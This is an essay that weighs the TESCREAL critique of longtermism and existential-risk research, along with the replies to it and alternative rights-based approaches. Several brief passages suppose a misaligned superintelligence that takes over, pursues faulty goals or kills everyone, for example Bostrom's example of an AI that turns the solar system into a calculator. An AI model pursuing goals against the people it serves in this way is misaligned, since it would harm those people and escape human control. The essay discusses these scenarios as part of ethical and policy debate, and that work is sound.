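# Is longtermism too narrow and too focused on AI? The TESCREAL critique, the replies and the alternatives

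## What longtermism, existential risk and TESCREAL mean

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we face today. Many of its supporters rank catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) as the greatest danger to that future. Critics reply that people who centre their vision of the far future on AI misjudge which threats humanity faces.

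### Longtermism and its arithmetic

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. The usual case for the view has three premises: future people matter morally as much as people alive today, there may be very many of them, and we can affect their lives.

Under the premise about moral standing, distance in time, like distance in space, does not make people matter less. Longtermists therefore reject what economists call pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that if ordinary morality lets us favour our close kin, we may also give each generation a little less weight than the one before it.

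*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much larger estimate of at least 10^32 lives of a century each if our descendants settle the stars, or 10^52 comparable lives if they exist as computer simulations.

The premise that we can affect these future lives is the most doubtful, since hardly anyone can predict what an action will do in a thousand years. Longtermists respond by looking for events that we can influence now and whose effects would last. Extinction is the obvious example. Other events would change civilisation's course without ending it, for instance by locking in a society's values for a very long time.

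Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Plain longtermists can rank the far future alongside poverty or disease, but strong longtermists need a reason why it outweighs them. That reason usually comes from a way of adding up value.

Total utilitarians hold that we should make the sum of welfare in the world as large as possible, where welfare means how well each life goes. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which ten billion people exist, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising everyone adds 10 billion units of welfare and each new person adds 1.5, so a total utilitarian prefers creating people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian, who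 cares about welfare per person, always prefers raising everyone, because that brings the average to 2, while creating new people leaves it below 1.5.

Expected value extends the sum to uncertain outcomes by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that the newcomers in the example would number 10^16, but that the plan to bring them about has only a one-in-a-million chance of success. Its expected gain is 0.000001 × 1.5 × 10^16, or 15 billion units, which is more than the certain 10 billion from doubling the welfare of everyone alive. Many people find this hard to accept, because the same reasoning lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh almost any certain benefit. Some longtermists accept the result. Others say that their case doesn't depend on it, since they think the real chances of catastrophe are about as large as the everyday risks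 for which people wear seatbelts.

The argument from large numbers doesn't necessarily fail without total utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas point out that our choices don't affect a great many beings, including every human and animal that has already lived. Call the size of this background population Z and its average welfare z. Adding n people with welfare w then changes the overall average by n(w − z)/(Z + n). When n is small relative to Z, this change is roughly proportional to n, so even an average utilitarian has reason to care how many people come into existence, provided that their lives go better than the background average. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present human population. But the change is no longer roughly proportional to n once n approaches Z, which might well happen with 10^32 or more future people.

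### Existential risk

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

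Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) aimed to clarify the concept he had defined in 2002 and improve the classification. The revised definition, which Cremer and Kemp quote, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a shorter definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

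Both of Bostrom's definitions cover extinction and lost potential separately, while Ord's refers only to potential and treats extinction as one way of losing it. Extinction is easy to understand, and Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe help show what else counts as lost potential. In the earlier version, several classes refer to posthumanity, a stage at which technology has taken minds and bodies far beyond present human limits. The 2013 version refers instead to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature.

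| Class in 2002 | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | All-out nuclear war | Extinction before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses after using up the resources needed to rebuild it | Failure to reach maturity, through collapse or a plateau |
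| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values | Maturity in an irredeemably flawed form |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | Evolutionary competition wears away our core values | Ruin after maturity |

Cremer and Kemp observe that if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, this would count as a crunch, and therefore as an existential catastrophe. Their reading is fair, since Bostrom listed "technological arrest" among the crunches. But he thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking, so stagnation matters more to his definition than it did to his priorities. Ord's definition does not mention technology,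 but applying it still requires a judgment about what humanity's potential consists of.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets no threshold for deaths. A war that killed billions would fall outside it if the survivors could eventually go on to achieve everything that humanity might otherwise have achieved. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable risk, and he said that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either. He added that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious. He did list all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, because we cannot be sure that humanity or its civilisation would survive.

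The word "desirable" also raises a problem that Bostrom noted but did not resolve. Many people alive now would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If "desirable" means desirable for them, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died first.

The wider term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of very large harm worldwide, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. The choice between this term and "existential risk" affects which problems look urgent. Bostrom classed moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as endurable. He included only runaway warming in his list of "bangs" (sudden disasters that cause extinction), and he put it last.

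Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, three years after publishing his definition of existential risk. Under his direction, the institute became a centre for the study of such risks. According to Cremer and Kemp, it received money from Elon Musk and, by the end of 2021, more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Cremer worked at the institute when she and Kemp published their criticism of the field. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

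### Where AI enters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans. Neither term has a settled test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

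Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. In 2002, Bostrom described how alignment could fail. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This could happen without malice if the machine had the power to reach its goal and its makers had forgotten to build in the other things they cared about.

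At that time, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs. He ordered them roughly by how probable he thought they were, but warned that he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A genetically engineered pathogen came fifth. AI also appeared among the shrieks, as a machine that takes over and carries out faulty goals.

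### The seven parts of TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023, in a draft of a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. It spread before the paper came out. In June 2023, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. The acronym has eight letters but stands for seven names, because effective altruism supplies two letters. The descriptions and dates below mostly follow the organisation Globaia's summary of the paper, so they give the critics' view of each part.

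- **Transhumanism:** people can and should use technology to transcend human limits, for instance through brain implants or indefinitely long lives. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism that looks to free markets and technology for limitless growth in intelligence and order. Its institute opened in 1988.
- **Singularitarianism:** self-improving AI will soon surpass humans and bring a rupture in history, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in 2045.
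- **Cosmism:** our descendants, among them conscious AIs and uploaded minds, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a manifesto for it in 2010.
- **Rationalism:** a community that grew up around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and that tries to train human reasoning; many members came to see AI as the problem that matters most.
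- **Effective altruism:** a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011.
- **Longtermism:** in this account, the ethic that draws the other parts together and makes the far future matter more than nearly anything happening today.

The last description fits strong longtermism better than longtermism in general. Some of the others are less contentious. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes the label but describes transhumanism in much the same way, adding echolocation to the list of possible enhancements. Globaia also notes that people associated with one of these ideologies need not hold all the views in the summary.

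Much of the dispute over priorities takes place within effective altruism. Its members compare cause areas, broad problems such as global health or AI risk, and ask where an extra dollar or worker would do the most good. One factor is neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. The movement began with global poverty, but members who gave weight to the very large number of people who might live in the far future began to favour work on existential risk.

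### Two complaints

This debate often mixes two separate complaints. Gebru and Torres argue that the framework behind much of the drive for AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", in the words of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, a way of studying existential risk based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

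One objection is that the concept of existential risk is too narrow. If it is defined in terms of humanity's technological potential, a famine or war from which the species recovers becomes a lower priority, however badly it harms the people who live through it. The other objection is that, under any definition, AI gets too much attention compared with pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

A person can think longtermism is too narrow without thinking it is too focused on AI, or the reverse. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk may think an engineered virus is more likely than a superintelligence to end humanity. Someone with no interest in posthuman futures may still fear that AI will kill the people alive now, and that fear doesn't depend on any calculation about 10^32 descendants. Estimates of probability bear directly on how AI ranks among the risks, but they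 cannot settle whether a billion years of comfortable stagnation would be a catastrophe.

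## The argument that one ideology narrows the idea of existential risk

Gebru and Torres wrote their 2024 paper to explain why some of the best-funded organisations in the world want to build AGI. They read the writings of the people who lead the effort, journalists' reports on who pays for it, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the drive for AGI grew out of the TESCREAL ideologies, which in turn grew out of eugenics. They also argued, on engineering grounds, that nobody can make a machine safe if it has no defined purpose. Torres had also been arguing in essays since 2021 that people who hold this worldview misjudge which disasters matter.

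These claims usually appear together, but they need different evidence. Longtermists could be wrong about climate change even if their ideas had no link to eugenics, and Gebru and Torres could be right about the history even if AI is the greatest danger we face.

### People and donors in common

Gebru and Torres treat seven ideologies together partly because the same names appear in several of them. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated companion to their paper, lists Bostrom under four: transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. It lists Yudkowsky under Extropianism, singularitarianism and Rationalism. The institute he founded in 2000 to work on superintelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also appears under three.

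The donors overlap too. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, and its top contributors include Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Some of the same donors also funded companies trying to build AGI. Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Gebru and Torres name eight current or former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel and Andreessen, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

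This is good evidence that the groups share a history, though it is stronger for some parts of the acronym than for others. Goertzel is the only person Globaia lists under cosmism, and he appears under none of the other six headings. He is part of the history of AGI, having co-edited the first book on the subject in 2007, but that doesn't show that he shaped what longtermists think about pandemics.

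We also cannot infer a person's beliefs from their membership of a network. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold TESCREAL views, and that some have never heard of them. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work. Even for those people, we would want to know whether the ideology motivated them more than money or scientific ambition did. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) grants that profit has become a significant motive since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but holds that the race began for ideological reasons.

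### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that selective marriage could produce a more gifted race. In 1883 he named this project eugenics. Some eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children, and some tried to stop everyone else from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Nazi Germany used the Californian programme as a model.

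The link to transhumanism is Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after he popularised the word "transhumanism". Huxley thought that control over heredity would allow the human species to transcend itself.

Gebru and Torres call what followed a second wave of eugenics. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it possible, at least in theory, to alter people within a single generation, without the long wait of selective breeding. Second-wave eugenicists present enhancement as a personal choice and deny sharing the older movement's prejudices, a denial Gebru and Torres find dubious. They cite messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement racist or neo-Nazi. They also cite support in these communities for Charles Murray, co-author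 of *The Bell Curve*. Finally, they point to a scoring scheme within effective altruism, described by Cremer, the critic of the techno-utopian approach, in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points and only an IQ above 120 could earn any.

An idea's shameful origins count against people today only if the old attitudes survive and affect what people build or fund. Galton also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody criticises epidemiologists for using it. DAIR argues that the old attitudes do survive in the movement to build AGI. It says that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread there because of the movement's origins, and that the systems it produces harm marginalised groups.

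The mailing list and the scoring scheme show that some influential people in these circles ranked others by intelligence, as Galton did. But we can't infer from a handful of episodes how common such attitudes are among people who work on AI today. The episodes are even weaker evidence of why those people fear engineered viruses or superintelligence, and someone with ugly views about IQ can still be right about the danger of a pathogen.

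The seven ideologies also have roots besides Galton's eugenics. Globaia traces them all back to eugenics, but Torres's *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry, adds another root in Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century school whose members hoped to abolish death and settle space. The longtermist wish to fill the universe with minds plausibly owes more to the Cosmists than to Galton.

TIME's profile of Gebru reports the links to eugenics separately from the charge that these ideologies affect what their followers will tolerate. That charge doesn't depend on where the ideologies came from.

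### How survivable disasters come to look small

Torres's argument about priorities goes roughly as follows.

1. Most of the value that could ever exist lies in a vast future population of posthumans, many of them digital minds living in computer simulations.
2. What matters most about a catastrophe is whether it permanently blocks that future.
3. Next to the loss of that future, any disaster from which humanity recovers is small, however many people it kills.
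4. AI is the most powerful means of reaching that future and also the likeliest way to lose it, so AI comes before everything else.

Climate change, one of Torres's examples, shows how this affects a ranking of problems. Suppose that warming kills a billion people over the next few centuries and that civilisation then recovers. If 10^16 people could live in the future, the low estimate for a humanity that never leaves the Earth, a billion deaths would be one ten-millionth of those lives. Anyone who only adds up lives should therefore value cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten million as much as preventing the whole disaster. With 10^32 future lives, a cut of one in 10^23 would be enough. Bostrom's low ranking of climate change in 2002 fits this arithmetic.

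A careful longtermist would take climate change into account, because warming could weaken governments or start wars and so make extinction more likely. But a billion deaths from warming would then matter mainly for their effect on the odds of extinction. Many people who accept that future generations count will still find this a strange way to think about those deaths. Torres also considers AI important. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) lists the climate crisis and the "out-of-control AI race" among the problems that newly elected Democrats in the United States must urgently address.

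The argument is weaker as an attack on posthumanism than it first appears. The figure of 10^16 counts only ordinary people on Earth over a very long time, and it is already large enough to make the climate disaster look small. That comparison depends on adding up welfare across an enormous number of lives and on assuming that we can change the odds of those lives happening. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent could accept both and reach the same conclusion, while a transhumanist could reject it because they think we owe more to people already alive.

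The posthuman premise does matter elsewhere in the argument. It makes technological stagnation a catastrophe, and so it rules out the simplest response to a dangerous technology, which is not to develop it. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of emerging technology because he thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had become too dangerous. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this because giving up those technologies would also mean giving up utopia, so they had to find a way to build them without dying in the process. On Torres's account, the study of existential risk began as the search for a way to do this, and AI safety began as a branch of that study.

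Torres says "existential risk" essentially means "any event that would prevent us from establishing a cosmic posthuman utopia". This fits Bostrom's "crunches", but his definition also covers plain extinction, which a person can dread without caring about posthumans. Torres's paraphrase treats the most disputed part of the concept as the whole. Longtermists object to this and to other readings of their texts.

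Torres has a better case on the wording of Bostrom's definition, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not to human beings. If digital minds replaced us and flourished, our species would be gone, but intelligent life from Earth would have survived and might have fulfilled its potential. Under the definition, this would not obviously be an existential catastrophe.

It is harder to show that this reasoning actually guides people who put AI first. Gebru and Torres quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. When an interviewer asked him about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark was ranking extinction above surveillance, but someone with no interest in digital minds could have said the same.

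### AGI as paradise and as doom

In the last step of the argument, AI is both a way to reach utopia and a source of catastrophe. Torres explains the attraction by citing Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who has said that whoever solves intelligence can then solve everything else. If every problem is an engineering problem, a superintelligence can solve them all, including how to build utopia. A machine that powerful could also ruin everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned system, but he still wanted people to build an aligned one.

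Gebru and Torres describe the promise and the threat of AGI as two sides of the same coin. They think each supports the other, because if AGI will be either the best or the worst thing that ever happens, a company can say that the right people had better build it first. Torres therefore puts AI's boosters and its doomers in the same tradition, as Truthdig noted when introducing the acronym. The boosters include the effective accelerationists, who argue that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that their vision of the future and the effective altruists' are "more or less identical". The two groups agree far less about how likely disaster is, and settling that disagreement would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to permit a new AI system than settling how similar their visions are.

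Gebru and Torres would prefer that engineers not try to build AGI, for a reason drawn from ordinary safety engineering. A bridge must carry a certain load and a medical device must treat a certain condition, so engineers know what to test. A machine meant to do anything for anyone has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design tests to establish what it should and should not be used for. They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety".

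One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for tasks such as summarising papers and solving mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. The size of general systems is also a problem because developers are less likely to know what is in their training data. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images that developers used to train popular image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

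They also argue that general systems take resources from narrower ones. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages. They also point to workers in Kenya, who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to train OpenAI's filters.

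This engineering argument seems to me the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the claims about eugenics or on any view about the far future. But it proves a little less than Gebru and Torres want. Engineers can learn a good deal by testing a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps someone make a poison. They cannot infer from those results that the system is safe in uses nobody thought to test. That is a reason to be cautious about releasing general systems, and perhaps to prefer narrow ones, but it doesn't show that no amount of testing could ever be adequate.

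### What Torres thinks "alignment" would bring

By autumn 2026, Torres was arguing that even a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would almost certainly mean the end of our species. The more familiar fear is that a misaligned one will kill everyone.

Torres's argument starts from the premises that an existential catastrophe is any event that prevents the posthuman utopia, and that alignment means making sure a superintelligence causes no such catastrophe. Torres concludes that an aligned AI, in the sense the field's founders gave the term, is one that brings the utopia about. Posthumans, most of them digital minds, would live in that utopia, and biological humans would have no lasting place in it. Torres therefore calls the ultimate aims of AI safety broadly "pro-extinctionist", but limits the charge to the field "as traditionally conceived".

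Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. Torres's recent evidence includes an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as predicting that superintelligence will let people radically alter their biology and even upload their minds within three to eight years.

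Torres's argument holds only if the people who control the first superintelligence will want a posthuman future and will use the machine to get it. An AI can leave a utopia possible without creating one. A system that did what its users asked, harmed nobody and left the question of posthumanity to later generations would be aligned in the ordinary sense. Musk's post makes this more believable in his case, but it doesn't establish what everyone else who works on alignment wants.

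Wanting a posthuman future also doesn't require ending the human one. Globaia quotes Goertzel's promise of an indefinite lifespan for "those who choose to leave biology behind", which implies that other people could stay as they are. Torres might reply that people wouldn't be free to make that choice for long in a world run by far more capable minds. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about power and competition that needs a separate argument.

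"Extinction" also covers outcomes that most people would judge very differently. A machine might kill everyone, or over some centuries people might have fewer children while more of them chose to upload their minds, until no biological humans remained. If everyone involved in the gradual version had consented, it's not clear who would have been wronged, although one might still think that the world had lost something.

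If Torres is right, technical progress on alignment isn't reassuring by itself, because it makes a machine better at serving whoever controls it. Public money for "AI safety" could then help the wrong people succeed. Slowing the AI race wouldn't be enough either if the people in it kept the same goals. That leaves not building superintelligence, at least while the people building it have these goals. Torres once accepted Kurzweil's view that nothing can stop technological progress, but now rejects it.

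This brings Torres close in practice to Yudkowsky, even though Torres regards him as a leading TESCREAList. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built in the near future will almost certainly kill everyone, and in 2023 he called for shutting its development down. Torres could support much the same ban for the next few years, but also fears the "glorious transhumanist future" that Yudkowsky still hopes to reach in the end.

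### A version that needs no eugenics

A person can object to longtermist priorities without taking a position on Galton or posthumans. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) do so in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how governments and companies use automated systems. They say that they take both immediate and long-term risks from AI seriously, and they accept the moral claim that future people matter. But they reject the method longtermists use to get from that claim to a list of priorities.

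Loi and colleagues begin with technological determinism. They argue that if we treat superintelligence as inevitable, we ask only how to align it and stop asking whether we want it or who should decide. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. They also cite MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argued that business could go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". The charge fits Altman better, because MacAskill and Moorhouse were extrapolating a trend, and one can think a trend is likely to continue without thinking that nobody could stop it.

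Loi and colleagues also object to treating guesses about AI as if they were measured probabilities. We can measure the chance that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity come from asking people what they think. Loi and colleagues argue that putting such an estimate into an expected-value calculation makes it seem more reliable than it is, and that multiplying it by an almost infinite future lets it override any concern about the present. They are right that the estimates are uncertain. But governments also have to act on uncertain estimates about wars and financial crises, and they would still have to guess if they refused to state a probability.

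Loi and colleagues' more original argument is that longtermists may favour risks with short causal chains, such as a misaligned AI killing everyone in one step, because those are easier to model. A longer chain might start with governments violating human rights, after which democracies decay, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with a threat to civilisation. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and they say longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common the bias is. The longer chain also has more steps that might not happen, so some of the difference in attention may be justified. Still, longtermists can't dismiss the objection as short-sighted, because it is also about protecting the distant future.

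Loi and colleagues also object that expected-value reasoning isn't neutral, even though a policy of preventing extinction seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. In many moral theories, people's rights limit what others may do to them, however large the benefit elsewhere. These rights are hard to include in an expected-value calculation, so they tend to be left out. A government that reasoned only by adding up future lives could justify a great deal of surveillance in the name of preventing a catastrophe.

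Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a politically convenient risk for AI companies to worry about. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if AI causes extinction, profits will no longer matter. Rules against discriminatory software or exploitative labelling work, by contrast, cost money now. The paper also describes how effective altruist donors reach lawmakers. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows access to a powerful office, but Loi and colleagues offer no evidence on whether the fellow changed any decision.

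They propose replacing the longtermist method with one that starts from rights and the people AI affects. For example, an authority would assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and affected people would take part in the assessment. AlgorithmWatch's own research includes a study of chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, which found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. The organisation also investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

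Such work gives officials something definite to enforce, and voters can dispute the results. It is less useful for a danger that has no victims yet. Officials can use an impact assessment to find out whom a welfare algorithm has wrongly refused, but to judge a system that might help someone make a new pathogen, they would need some kind of forecast. Loi and colleagues are willing to borrow quantitative and forecasting methods as long as these remain subordinate to justice and autonomy. They do not say how a government should choose between reducing a small chance of a very large disaster and addressing a certain but smaller injustice.

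## The argument that risk analysis should be separated from longtermist values

Some of the most detailed criticism of longtermist methods comes from people who study existential risk professionally. Cremer and Luke Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* online in December 2021, when Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They want more research on human extinction, and Cremer has said both are longtermists of a sort. But they object that the field mixes finding out what could kill everyone with deciding what humanity ought to become.

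### Three beliefs and an ideal type

The techno-utopian approach is based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which reinforce one another. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will regard losing the high-tech future as the worst thing that could happen, and may accept exceptional measures to prevent it. People who hold only one need not agree. For example, a total utilitarian who expects technology to make most lives miserable has no reason to fear stagnation.

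Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model of what many different cases have in common. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general although no two capitalist countries are the same. They find it in the field's best-known books, including *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 together had 1,046 citations. One of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24, but it had been out for only three years.

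Real people may not fit an ideal type. When Cremer announced the paper, co-written with Kemp, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board, one commenter said that most recent longtermist research doesn't depend on these assumptions. Another imagined someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives each future person only 1% of the weight of a person alive now. The commenter thought this person would make many of the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

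That is only partly true. If people live for 80 years, about 10 trillion would live during that time. At 1% each, they would count as much as 100 billion people today, or more than twelve times the present population, which is a strong reason to prevent extinction. But this person would have to cut the chance of extinction by almost one percentage point to do as much good as preventing a disaster that kills a billion people. Someone who gives full weight to 10^16 future people would only have to cut it by one in ten million. Moderate longtermists therefore have much less reason to neglect disasters from which humanity would recover.

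### Values inside the definitions

Bostrom's account of existential risk explicitly includes technological maturity as a goal, so readers who dislike that goal can see what they are rejecting. Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined and proposes that we first reduce existential risk to a low level, then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what future to pursue.

Cremer and Kemp argue that we need some idea of our potential before we can say what threatens it or know that we have made it safe. They add that Ord describes that potential in techno-utopian terms anyway. *The Precipice* ends with a vision of space settlement, and Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might disagree.

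Cremer and Kemp's example of life without agriculture is not very persuasive. One commenter on the Forum pointed out that a future without industry could mean that almost half of all children die, which we can find appalling without any interest in posthumans. Cremer and Kemp also concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out most futures that anyone might choose, so we can guard against those disasters without first agreeing on an ideal society.

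The circularity matters more when people disagree about the protective measures. Some people think slowing down technology would make us safer, while others think it would mean giving up the future that technology could bring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a much smaller crisis, people who all wanted fewer deaths still disagreed bitterly about what governments should do.

The definitions are also vague, because none specifies how much potential humanity must lose or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

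### Categories that nobody can apply

To decide whether a disaster is existential or merely a global catastrophe, we have to know whether civilisation would recover from it. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone knows this, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead. Ord draws a milder distinction between direct risks and "risk factors", which make other catastrophes more likely, and he thinks risk factors deserve some resources too.

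Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't reliably draw this distinction either. Researchers often class misaligned AI as a direct risk, but nobody has given a complete account of how it would lead to extinction. Ord himself calls the case for AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". Cremer and Kemp suspect that the lack of evidence helps AI rank higher as a risk, because nobody can yet rule out an invented scenario in which AI kills everyone, whereas climate change scenarios have to fit a large body of data.

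They would ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what routes, rather than whether it "is an existential risk". This is a better question, but answering it takes knowledge of how societies break down that they say nobody has. Their suspicion about AI is also unproven. We have no record of what a superintelligence does because nobody has built one, and the lack of a record doesn't show whether one would be harmless or deadly.

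### Methods from other fields

Climate scientists and disaster planners study who is in the path of a harmful event, how easily it would hurt them, and what damage the response might do, as well as the event itself. Cremer and Kemp say existential risk researchers mostly study a short list of events. Ord, for instance, discusses supervolcanoes, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure that the rest of the world depends on.

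Another of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying probably wouldn't cause a global catastrophe by itself, but if a nuclear war stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been preventing would happen very quickly. Researchers who study war and climate separately could easily miss this risk.

Cremer and Kemp think technological determinism explains some of this neglect, because determinists have little reason to study the companies and governments that build dangerous technologies. Loi and colleagues also criticise determinism. Bostrom conjectured that, unless technological development stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. He and Ord therefore favour "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the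 protective ones come first.

Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think that this is easier than a ban. To do it well, governments would have to predict which uninvented technologies will be dangerous, and then steer many connected fields at once. A ban has worked at least once. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile uses of weather modification, and research on the subject seems to have declined. This is a counterexample to the claim that no technology can be stopped, though it doesn't show that states would give up a technology they expected to decide wars.

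They also noticed that existential risk researchers were more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI. They suggested this is because techno-utopians need AI but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A Forum commenter answered that people in the community regularly proposed stopping or regulating AI. Yudkowsky's public call for a shutdown in 2023 also makes the charge look dated, at least for some of the field.

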